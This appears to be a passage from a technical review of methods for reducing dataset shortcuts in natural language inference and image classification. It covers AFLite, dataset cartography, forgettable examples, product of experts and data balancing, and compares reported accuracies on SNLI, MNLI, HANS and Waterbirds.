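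The human scores are the best evidence that AFLite removes more than bias. People don't need shortcuts, so a filter that removed only biased pairs should leave their accuracy roughly unchanged. Human accuracy falls from 88.1% to 77.8%, which nearly doubles the error rate. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. In one removed pair that they print, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis "A man smiles" is labelled an entailment, which is hard to dispute. In one pair that AFLite kept, an older gentleman speaks at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral, although many people would call it an entailment. As with z-filtering, deleting sound pairs raises the share of doubtful ones, which lowers human accuracy.

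### Dataset cartography

AFLite deletes one end of the range, the predictable examples, and keeps everything else. That includes pairs that models always get wrong because the label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues separate these from merely difficult pairs by recording what happens to each one during training. After every epoch (one pass over the data), they note the probability *p* that the model gives to the pair's label. Over *E* epochs they compute two numbers:

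confidence = (1/*E*) × Σ *p*

variability = √((1/*E*) × Σ (*p* − confidence)²)

Confidence is the average probability and variability its standard deviation. Three invented pairs show how they work:

| Type of pair | *p* after each of four epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
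| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Plotting every pair by these two numbers gives a "data map", hence the name cartography. "Ambiguous" means ambiguous for the model, and people may find the same pair clear. Most of SNLI is easy to learn. The measures are fairly stable between training runs, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 on WinoGrande. The method needs a full training run before it can select any examples, so it doesn't save computation the first time.

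Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new RoBERTa-large models on the third of each dataset with the highest variability, the third with the lowest confidence, and a random third. They tested out-of-distribution generalisation on NLI Diagnostics.

| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostics, trained on SNLI | MNLI matched | Diagnostics, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
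| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third does not lower accuracy on ordinary test data, whereas z-filtering SNLI without adding new pairs lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 5.5 points. Part of the difference is that RoBERTa-large needs less data, since training on even a random third of SNLI lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 points. Selection by variability also doesn't target particular words or labels, so the ambiguous third can keep biased pairs if the model's predictions on them vary during training. Still, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer label-correlated words in a similar subset than in a random one.

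The gains on NLI Diagnostics are encouraging but small, at about 20 more correct answers out of 1,105, and each score is the best of three runs. The two groups both trained RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI, yet one reports 72.6% on the predicate-argument pairs and the other 67.9%. Le Bras and colleagues found that training on a random third of SNLI beat training on the full dataset by almost five points on the knowledge pairs, while Swayamdipta and colleagues found it 1.4 points worse. Differences of two or three points on these subsets can easily come from details of training.

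The QNLI result is stronger because the test set is larger. On Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to the documents, a model trained on the ambiguous third reaches 83.9%, against 81.7% for all the data and 78.3% for a random third. Swayamdipta and colleagues did not test on HANS, so their results don't show how ambiguous pairs affect the overlap heuristic.

Only WinoGrande offers a direct comparison with AFLite. All subsets contain a third of the training data, and the out-of-distribution test is the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older, expert-written set of similar puzzles:

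| Training data | WinoGrande validation | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Forgettable | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Hard to learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous | 78.7 | 87.6 |

The ambiguous third scores highest of the subsets on both tests, but its lead over AFLite on WSC is one point, or about four questions out of 424. The WinoGrande scores also need careful interpretation, because Sakaguchi and colleagues had already used AFLite to filter the official test data. Scores on such data favour models trained on difficult examples and are a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary ones.

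### Why some easy examples have to stay

A model trained only on the most ambiguous examples can fail to learn if the selection is too narrow. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on smaller and smaller shares of the most ambiguous examples in WinoGrande. It did well with the top 25% or more, but performed at chance with the top 17% or less, even after several restarts. Random subsets of the same sizes worked until they shrank to 1%.

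When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples, training no longer failed, and accuracy on WinoGrande was higher than with a random subset of the same size. Accuracy eventually fell again as they replaced more of the subset, and on WSC the mixtures did no better than random data. Easy examples apparently give the model a clear enough signal to start learning, but adding more after that helps little.

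The failure may depend on the number of examples as well as their difficulty. The top 17% of WinoGrande is about 6,900 examples. AFLite's stricter version of SNLI also keeps about 17% of the original dataset, but that is 92,000 pairs, and RoBERTa did learn from them. Nobody ran the WinoGrande experiment on SNLI or MNLI, so the right share of easy pairs for those datasets is unknown.

### Wrong labels among the hard examples

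The hard-to-learn group is less useful than the ambiguous one partly because labelling errors are concentrated in it. To test for this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained, which lowered the flipped examples' confidence scores. They trained a simple classifier to detect flipped labels from these scores alone and applied it to the original datasets. In SNLI, it flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or too unclear to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs.

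AFLite keeps pairs that seem mislabelled because classifiers rarely predict a wrong label. Selection by variability leaves many of them out, since a pair has low variability when the model consistently rejects its label. A third of SNLI is about 183,000 pairs, so the 15,000 suspect ones would make up at most 8% of the hard-to-learn third, which is apparently too few to do RoBERTa-large much harm. A weaker model may do worse. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022), the much smaller DistilRoBERTa scored only 58.6% on SNLI after training on its own hard-to-learn third.

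Leaving out the hard-to-learn pairs may also remove useful counterexamples. In *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, Adila and Kang (2021) followed MNLI training pairs across the data map and marked those that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. Over eight epochs, these pairs either stayed in the hard-to-learn region or moved towards the ambiguous one. The study is preliminary and relies on reading plots by eye. If it is right, some of the best counterexamples are in the same region as mislabelled pairs, and neither confidence nor variability can separate the two.

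### Forgettable examples

Another way to find difficult examples is to look for those that a model learns and then gets wrong later in training. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, call an example forgettable if this happens at least once, or if the model never gets it right. They looked for such examples in MNLI with models much weaker than the one they wanted to improve. One was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and encodes the premise and hypothesis separately. After five epochs, 63,390 of MNLI's 392,703 training pairs were forgettable for this model, compared with 17,748 for BERT-base. A weak model has to rely on simple clues, so the pairs it fails on should include many where those clues suggest the wrong label.

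Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that neither word overlap nor negation works as a shortcut among the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs, although they hadn't specified either shortcut to the model. They measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but 0.26 and 0.30 among the forgettable pairs. Words such as "no", "not" and "never" appear in 31.5% of all contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs, but among the forgettable pairs the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%.

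Training on these pairs alone gives poor accuracy. BERT-base scores 68.2% on MNLI after training on the 63,390 forgettable pairs, against 79.9% with as many random pairs. On HANS it scores 55.4%, better than with the random pairs (51.8%) but well below the 63.1% it gets from the full dataset. With only the 17,748 pairs that BERT itself forgets, it scores 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. These pairs are few, and a large share of them are probably mislabelled.

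Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore don't delete anything. They train BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs and then on the forgettable pairs for three more, with a learning rate five times lower so that the model changes less:

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 62.9 ± 1.5 |
| Then 63,390 random pairs | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Then BERT's own forgettable pairs | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 1.4 |
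| Then the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 0.7 |

HANS accuracy rises by 7.6 points and MNLI accuracy falls by 1.3. Extra training on random pairs hardly changes either score, so the gain comes from the choice of pairs. The model has already learned from the easy pairs in the first stage, and the second stage only corrects it. In the WinoGrande comparison, by contrast, the model trained on forgettable examples alone, and it scored slightly lower on WSC than when trained on a random subset.

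The approach also works on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. It raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.0% on a test set designed to defeat a known shortcut, and from 86.1% to 87.1% on the ordinary development set. Improving accuracy on a challenge set therefore doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy.

These HANS scores cover both the entailment and non-entailment halves, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also looked at how often the model predicts entailment. BERT trained on ordinary MNLI already gives HANS entailments a higher probability of entailment than it gives non-entailments. But both probabilities are so high that the usual cut-off of 0.5 labels nearly everything as entailment, and a much higher cut-off would separate the two groups better. After training on the forgettable pairs, 0.5 is about the best cut-off. Some of the gain therefore comes from correcting overconfidence,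 and the model needn't have learned anything new about sentence structure.

The same shift appears on ordinary MNLI pairs. Accuracy on entailments with high word overlap falls from 89.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments rises only from 85.5% to 86.9%. Overlap does predict entailment in this data, so the model loses more accuracy than it gains by relying on it less. AFLite's model may well have had a similar trade-off, since many high-overlap pairs had also been removed from its training data.

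The weak model also determines which shortcut the method corrects. After training on the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs, BERT did no better on MNLI-hard, Adversarial NLI or the stress tests. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead selected forgettable pairs using a model given only the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on the matched part of MNLI-hard rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. Selecting examples by difficulty removes the need to list suspicious words, but researchers still have to choose a weak model that relies on the shortcut they want to correct.

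## Why in-distribution accuracy falls, and when challenge-set accuracy rises

Training BERT-base on Seq-Z, the version of SNLI in which both human-written and generated pairs have to pass the z-filter, raises its accuracy on SNLI-hard by 2.5 points and lowers it on the full test set by 2.4. SNLI-hard is only a third of the test set, so the model gets about four more easy pairs wrong for every extra hard pair it gets right.

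### Accuracy on the easy pairs

Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypothesis alone. Those pairs are the easy part, and SNLI-hard is the other 33.0%. Accuracy on the full test set, *A*, is therefore a weighted average of accuracy on the easy part, *E*, and on the hard part, *H*:

*A* = 0.67*E* + 0.33*H*

Wu and colleagues published overall accuracy (*A*) and accuracy on hard pairs (*H*), but not accuracy on easy pairs (*E*), which has to be calculated as (*A* − 0.33*H*)/0.67. For BERT-base trained on the original SNLI, *E* is (90.45 − 0.33 × 80.34)/0.67, or 95.4%. It falls to 90.7% with Seq-Z and 87.1% with z-filtering alone. Per 1,000 test pairs, Seq-Z causes about 32 more errors on easy pairs than training on the original SNLI, and 8 fewer on hard ones. Filtering alone causes 56 more on easy pairs and only about one fewer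 on hard ones.

These figures don't show whether a model has become better at the task or has only stopped using the clue in the hypothesis. A crude model of guessing can help to separate the two. Suppose BERT really solves a share *s* of the pairs in both parts. On each of the others, it follows the clue with probability *u*, and otherwise picks one of the three labels at random. By construction, the clue is right on every easy pair and wrong on every hard one, so

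*E* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(*u* + (1 − *u*)/3)

*H* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)/3

A random guess is right one time in three, so lucky guesses in the hard part are half as common as errors in the easy part. This gives *s* = *H* − (1 − *E*)/2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *u* = (*E* − *H*)/(1 − *s*).

The last three columns below are calculated this way from Wu and colleagues' scores. PoE stands for product of experts, a method that changes the loss instead of the data.

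| Training | Full test set | SNLI-hard | Easy part | Solved (*s*) | Clue followed (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.45 | 80.34 | 95.4 | 78% | 69% |
| Z-filtering alone | 84.93 | 80.52 | 87.1 | 74% | 25% |
| Seq-Z | 88.08 | 82.82 | 90.7 | 78% | 36% |
| PoE on original SNLI | 90.25 | 82.92 | 93.9 | 80% | 54% |
| PoE on Seq-Z | 87.65 | 84.48 | 89.2 | 79% | 23% |

On these assumptions, Seq-Z doesn't make BERT any better at inference. BERT still solves 78% of the pairs, but it follows the clue about half as often. Its score on SNLI-hard rises because it now guesses on some pairs where it would have followed a wrong clue, and a third of those guesses are right. Filtering alone reduces reliance on the clue even more, but it also lowers the share of pairs the model solves by four points. On SNLI-hard the two effects cancel out, so the score barely changes.

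The assumptions are rough. Some hard pairs probably have doubtful labels, and even a model without shortcuts would do worse on those, so the table probably overstates how often BERT follows the clue. One-point differences in the solved share are within the variation between runs, but the four-point drop from filtering alone is too large to be explained that way.

If BERT solved the same 78% of pairs and ignored the clue completely, it would score about 85% on both parts, gaining five points on SNLI-hard and losing five on the full test set. A model can therefore avoid the trade-off only by solving more pairs or by still using the clue where it works. Z-Aug, which keeps all the original data, seems to do mostly the latter. By the same calculation, a model trained on it solves 79% of the pairs and follows the clue on 64% of the rest.

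### Three causes of the loss

Removing biased examples can lower in-distribution accuracy because the model loses a clue that works on the test set, because it has less training data, or because some of the deleted examples helped it learn the task. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

To measure the effect of losing the clue, researchers need a method that weakens the shortcut without deleting examples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did this with extra training on forgettable pairs, which lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points and raised HANS accuracy by 7.6. Seq-Z cut to the size of the original SNLI is a less clean control. It rules out a shortage of examples, and accuracy on the easy part is still only 90.2%, 5.3 points below ordinary training. But most of its pairs are machine-written. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT on the same number of pairs from their debiased generator,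 without z-filtering, accuracy on the easy part was 92.6%. About half of the drop therefore occurs without the filter, either because the generator's pairs already contain fewer clues or because they are poorer training material.

Training on a random subset of the same size shows how much of the change in accuracy comes from having less data. Le Bras and colleagues and Swayamdipta and colleagues make this comparison for their own selections, but Wu and colleagues do not make it for their 127,000 filtered pairs. The effect of having less data also depends on the model. Training RoBERTa-large on a random third of SNLI, for example, lowers its accuracy by less than a point.

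Comparing a filtered set with a random subset can also show whether the filter deleted examples that the model needed. If the filtered set differs only in having fewer clues, the model should do worse on typical examples and better on counterexamples. If it does worse on both, the loss of clues can't be the only cause. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on MNLI in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. (A coreset is a small subset meant to replace the full training set.) They divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether negation words were present, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their average accuracy weights the groups by their shares of the training data, so it measures in-distribution performance.

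They scored difficulty by EL2N, the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label after a short training run. Then they trained BERT on the hardest pairs or on as many random ones:

| MNLI pairs kept | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 60% | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| Hardest 60% | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| Random 40% | 78.8 | 60.5 |
| Hardest 40% | 61.5 | 46.0 |

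Deleting the easiest 40% of the pairs produces the familiar trade-off: average accuracy falls by 6 points and worst-group accuracy rises by 7. Deleting the easiest 60% lowers both drastically. The amount of data can't be the reason, because keeping a random 40% of the pairs instead of a random 60% lowers average accuracy by only 1.3 points. When Dharmasiri and colleagues instead drew 40% of the pairs from across the range of difficulty, average accuracy was 74.7% and worst-group accuracy was 65.6%. The easy pairs were therefore useful even for the group that the shortcut harms. Some of the improvement over training on only the hardest 40% may also come from diluting the wrong labels, which are concentrated among the hardest pairs.

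### Keeping the data and changing the loss

A filter gives each example a weight of either one or zero. Product of experts keeps all the examples and varies their influence on the main model. It needs a bias-only model, such as a classifier that sees just the hypothesis. If *p* stands for the main model's probabilities for the three labels and *b* for the bias-only model's, PoE combines them during training:

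*p′* = softmax(log *p* + *β* log *b*)

The softmax function turns the sums back into probabilities that add up to one. With *β* = 1, *p′* is just the product of *p* and *b*, rescaled. In Wu and colleagues' version, training minimises

L = Σ [CE(*l*, *p′*) + *γ* CE(*l*, *b*)]

where CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label *l*. The second term trains the bias-only model, and *γ* sets its weight. For testing, researchers discard the bias-only model and use *p* alone.

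Suppose that, for a pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody", the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives each label one third. With *β* = 1, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.9. The gradient that raises the main model's score for the correct label has a magnitude of one minus that label's combined probability, so it is 0.1 if the correct label is contradiction and 0.95 if it is neutral. The counterexample therefore has nearly ten times as much influence as the biased pair.

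With *β* = 2, it has about 160 times as much, so PoE comes close to deleting the biased pair. Wu and colleagues tried seven values of *β* between 0.05 and 2, and the largest was best in seven of their eight combinations of training and test data. But unlike a filter, PoE lets the biased pair correct the main model again if the model starts to get that pair wrong. If the model's probability for contradiction falls to 0.01, the pressure rises from 0.006 to 0.23. This may be why PoE on the original SNLI gains as much on SNLI-hard as Seq-Z does but loses only 0.2 points on the full test set.

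Two related methods adjust the bias-only model's influence differently. Learned-mixin replaces the fixed weight *β* with a learned one. Confidence regularisation trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one to reproduce its probabilities, after moving them closer to even for pairs where the bias-only model is confident and correct. The second model therefore learns to be less sure of those pairs without learning to reject the right answer.

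The table gives the accuracies Wu and colleagues list for the MNLI matched test set, its hard subset and HANS. All the models are versions of BERT-base.

| Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.11 | 75.88 | 54.36 |
| PoE, as first reported | 84.11 | 76.81 | 66.31 |
| PoE, Wu and colleagues' runs | 84.69 | 77.54 | 63.40 |
| Learned-mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 | 64.00 |
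| Confidence regularisation | 84.1 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| PoE on Z-Aug | 85.38 | 80.03 | 68.75 |

Learned-mixin removes the hypothesis clue almost completely. The easy pairs, which fastText got right, make up 53.9% of the matched set, so accuracy on them must have fallen from about 91% to about 80%, almost the same as on the hard pairs. Confidence regularisation gains nearly as much as learned-mixin on the hard pairs and loses nothing on the full set. Neither method is clearly better on the hard pairs than Z-Aug alone, which scores 78.60%.

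These scores need some caution. Wu and colleagues tuned PoE separately for each challenge set and found the results very sensitive to *β* and *γ*, so different models may have produced the scores in a single row. The HANS baselines also vary between papers. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) lists the same 69.1% for confidence regularisation but a baseline of 62.4%, which makes the gain 6.7 points, not 14.7. It also lists 69.2% for the paper that introduced learned-mixin, where Wu and colleagues list 64.0%. The higher figure probably comes from a simpler method of reweighting examples, which the learned-mixin paper also tested.

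Ghaddar and colleagues' method suggests that few examples need less weight. Their bias model is a small classifier on the third of BERT's twelve layers, where the representation still mostly reflects words and grammar. When it gives the correct label a probability *p* above 0.8, the example's weight in the main model's loss drops to 1 − *p*. All other examples keep full weight. The method also adds random noise to the words that the bias model relies on most.

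About 18% of MNLI's training pairs met the condition. HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.2%, while accuracy on MNLI's development set fell from 84.5% to 83.2%. With the noise but not the reweighting, HANS accuracy was 62.8%, so the noise alone had almost no effect. In another version, the bias model trained on all examples equally and became confident about 23% of the pairs. The main model then scored 81.5% on MNLI and 64.6% on HANS, both worse than in the first version. Reducing the influence of too many pairs has the same result as filtering out too many. Ghaddar and colleagues admit that they chose their settings using the challenge sets, which makes the gains look somewhat better than they would on an unknown shortcut.

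Their comparison also includes a PoE method by Sanh and colleagues, which uses a small, weak model to detect bias. It scored 81.4% on MNLI and 68.8% on HANS. With the ordinary loss added to the PoE loss, it scored 83.3% and 67.9%. Easy examples can therefore restore most of the lost in-distribution accuracy while lowering challenge-set accuracy by about one point.

### Product of experts on refined data

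Filtering and PoE can be combined, since filtering changes the data and PoE changes the loss. On SNLI-hard, PoE trained on Seq-Z scores 84.48%, against 82.82% for Seq-Z alone and 82.92% for PoE alone. The combined gain over ordinary training is 4.1 points, almost the sum of the separate gains, and the score is close to the 85% that BERT would reach by ignoring the clue. As expected, accuracy on the full test set falls, to 87.65%. Seq-Z leaves weak correlations in the data, and PoE apparently reduces the model's use of them.

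When Wu and colleagues combined PoE with Z-Aug on MNLI, accuracy rose on both the full matched set (to 85.38%) and the hard subset (to 80.03%). The HANS result of 68.75% is less convincing because each PoE score comes from a single run. Z-Aug alone averages 62.57% on HANS with a standard deviation of 5.91 points, so a lucky run without PoE could have scored about as high.

### Which examples to remove: evidence from image datasets

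Most recent work on pruning training data against shortcuts uses images. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on the counterexamples, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

On Waterbirds, keeping the hardest images can improve both average and worst-group accuracy, as long as enough remain. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the hardest 40% by EL2N score and got 98.0% average and 74.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 96.6% and 58.2% for a random 40%. Keeping the easiest 40% reduced worst-group accuracy to 30.2%, although the average was still 95.2%. When they kept only 5% of the data, the hardest images gave worse results than random ones on both measures (85.2% and 31.9%, compared with 95.3% and 44.7%).

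The result does not carry over reliably to other data. Across the study's ten datasets, keeping the hardest 40% of examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than random selection on six, the same on one and lower on three. The three included both text datasets, MNLI and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping difficult examples only if the subset is large enough to match the average accuracy of a random subset of similar size. This safeguard is sensible but strict, because the hardest 60% of MNLI would fail it even though it improved worst-group accuracy.

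Balancing the groups isn't enough either. Dharmasiri and colleagues built very small subsets of Waterbirds and of a dataset of car images, taking the same number of examples from each group and varying only their difficulty. Training on the hardest examples worked no better than training on random ones, and often worse. When they selected by difficulty alone, leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy in some of the smallest subsets. Those 3% probably include mislabelled and very unusual images.

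A single difficulty score also mixes up two things. An ordinary waterbird on land can score as harder than an unusual waterbird on water, just because of its background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, therefore measure the difficulty of the shortcut and of the real task separately:

1. Train a biased model, giving more weight after each pass to the examples with the lowest loss. This makes it rely on the shortcut more and more.
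2. Freeze it and train a second model on the combined predictions of the two, much as in PoE, so that the second model has to learn what the shortcut can't explain.
3. Record each example's average loss under each model.
4. Keep examples with a high loss under the biased model, which are mostly counterexamples, up to the target size.
5. Fill any remaining places with examples that do fit the shortcut. For larger subsets, choose those that the second model finds easiest, and for small ones, sample across its range of difficulty.

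With 10% of the data, the method gives higher worst-group accuracy than training on everything. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.97 / 81.15 | 96.69 / 62.15 | 92.83 / 91.91 |
| Coloured digits (cMNIST) | 76.01 / 56.61 | 24.76 / 1.82 | 91.76 / 83.37 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 87.27 / 73.15 | 81.77 / 65.97 | 84.95 / 79.40 |
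| UrbanCars-B | 83.30 / 66.00 | 76.07 / 51.07 | 86.93 / 84.27 |

Average accuracy falls on Waterbirds and MetaShift and rises on the other two. The rise on the coloured digits is probably not a gain in in-distribution accuracy. Colour matches the digit in 99.5% of the training images, so a model that relied on colour would score nearly 100% on similar test images. The model trained on all the data scores only 76%, which suggests that the correlation doesn't hold in the test set. Removing the shortcut should raise average accuracy on such a test.

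Keeping the hardest 10% of examples by EL2N comes close on Waterbirds, with 88.13% worst-group accuracy, but reaches only 35.19% on MetaShift and 28.53% on UrbanCars-B, well below random selection. Fazla and Hashemi tested only images, each with one known shortcut. It is therefore unclear whether their method would work on natural language inference data, where a hypothesis can contain several clues at once.

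### Hard examples that teach the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that some hard examples teach the network the shortcut, although keeping hard examples assumes that they mostly contradict it. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects and animals, and then tested whether the line made the network mistake another class for that one. The network relied heavily on the line when the 100 images were those whose subject was hardest to recognise, but hardly used it when they were the easiest. The network gains little from the line if it can classify an image correctly from the subject alone.

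Mulchandani and Kim therefore prune a small number of the hardest examples, without needing to know which ones contain the shortcut. They designed the method for weak shortcuts. In one experiment, 10% of the men in the training portraits wear glasses and none of the women do, which is enough to make the network misclassify many women with glasses. They also report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with strong shortcuts, and their test data include Waterbirds and MNLI. Their university, NC State (2025), reports that the pruning has no significant adverse effects.

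This seems to contradict AFLite, which deletes easy examples, but the strength of the shortcut may explain the difference. Suppose a contradiction is hard to recognise except for the word "nobody". In SNLI, where that word is a strong clue, a simple classifier will label the pair correctly, so AFLite is likely to delete it. If the word were only a weak clue, the same pair would look hard. The two methods might therefore remove the same pair, one as easy and the other as hard.

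D3M, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates how each training example affects accuracy on the worst-performing group and removes the examples that lower it most. It therefore does not use difficulty as a substitute for harm, and it usually deletes only a small part of the data.

### Removing examples by quota

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) studied differences in accuracy between classes. This is a simpler problem than shortcuts because the labels already show each example's class. They found that pruning methods can reduce accuracy on difficult classes while average accuracy still looks good. One method, much like dataset cartography, keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, it had removed some classes entirely by the time 10% of the data remained.

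DRoP instead trains a model on the full dataset, measures its error rate for each class on held-out data, and keeps more examples of the classes with higher error rates. It deletes examples at random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues report that this makes accuracy more even across classes than training on the full dataset does, with a tolerable drop in average accuracy.

Removing training examples can reduce errors on the worst class while raising the average error, as an example with two classes of numbers shows. The narrow class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier separates them with a threshold. If the classes are equally large, the threshold with the fewest errors gets 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class wrong. Randomly removing half of the narrow class moves the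 best threshold to −1/3, where both error rates are 9.1%. The wide class's error rate falls by 3 points, but the average across the two classes rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

If a filter instead deletes the most typical examples near the centre of each class, it also removes more of the narrow class, but the threshold hardly moves because those examples were too far away to affect it. A filter can therefore make a dataset more balanced while leaving the trained model's decisions almost unchanged.

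### Deleting examples after training

The timing of the deletion matters too. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether a trained network forgets a shortcut after the examples that taught it are deleted. The researchers removed all examples with the spurious pattern and continued training on the rest for 70 epochs, as long as the original training. On all three datasets, the network relied on the pattern about as much as before. The remaining examples didn't contain the pattern, so they provided little training signal against it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues corrected a trained model, but their forgettable pairs included many in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. For deletion alone to help, researchers probably have to train a new model from the start.

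## What filtering leaves in the data

Filters do not remove every clue to the label. The strongest features in Wu and colleagues' final SNLI set still have a z of about 17, and a hypothesis-only model scores 48.5% on AFLite's hardest version of SNLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that a better algorithm would not solve this. They use "balancing" to mean adding or deleting examples so that features give less information about the label, and they argue that too little of it leaves shortcuts in the data while too much leaves nothing for a model to learn.

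### From single words to whole texts

Schwartz and Stanovsky start from the competency assumption, that no single word should give any information about the label. They illustrate it with a training set of four tiny reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But each pair of words has only one label, so a model can get all four reviews right either by learning that "not" reverses the next word or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs fails on new reviews. It labels "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess the label for "good" alone.

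If the dataset contains 100 copies of each review, "good" occurs 200 times, half of them in positive reviews, so its z-statistic is 0. "Very good" occurs 100 times, always in positive reviews. With two labels, the expected share is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so z is 10. A filter that tests only single words would keep everything. Z-filtering also tests pairs of adjacent words, so it would catch "very good", but it would miss similar patterns in three-word phrases and between words that are further apart.

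Balancing the pairs too would require as many negative "very good" reviews as positive ones, and the same for the other three pairs. No rule would then predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but together they determine it, so balancing the pairs means adding each pair again with the wrong output. In real text, if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words also balances each whole text, so even a perfect reader could only guess the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate size would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

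Z-filtering stays far from that extreme, because a statistical test can't flag a combination that is too rare. At a z ceiling of 17, even a single word can occur more than 100 times, always with the same label, without being flagged. Most long combinations are much rarer, so the filter doesn't flag them either. The task remains learnable, but many rare, perfectly reliable clues also stay in the data.

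NLI datasets can also avoid the dilemma when the clues are in the hypothesis. Suppose a dataset contained every hypothesis three times, once with a premise that entails it, once with one that contradicts it and once with a neutral one. Every combination of words in the hypothesis, up to the whole sentence, would appear equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance. A model that read both sentences could still learn the task. VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, uses a similar method, pairing each question with two images that give different answers. But this doesn't work for word overlap, which depends on both sentences, just as the correct label does. Balancing every combination of premise words and hypothesis words would remove the information needed to predict the label.

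### Correlations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance would be desirable. People fill gaps in what they read with default assumptions. If asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, most people would have said Joe Biden, although the right answer would be different if the conversation was about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Likewise, people assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, which is usually but not always true. A model needs such defaults when the context is incomplete, but it will make mistakes if it relies only on them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, which they see good reason to stop models from learning as defaults.

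Joshi and colleagues add that features the label depends on are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Still, the objection is probably weaker against filtering SNLI or MNLI, because a model like BERT learns most of its general knowledge from its pretraining text, which the filter doesn't touch.

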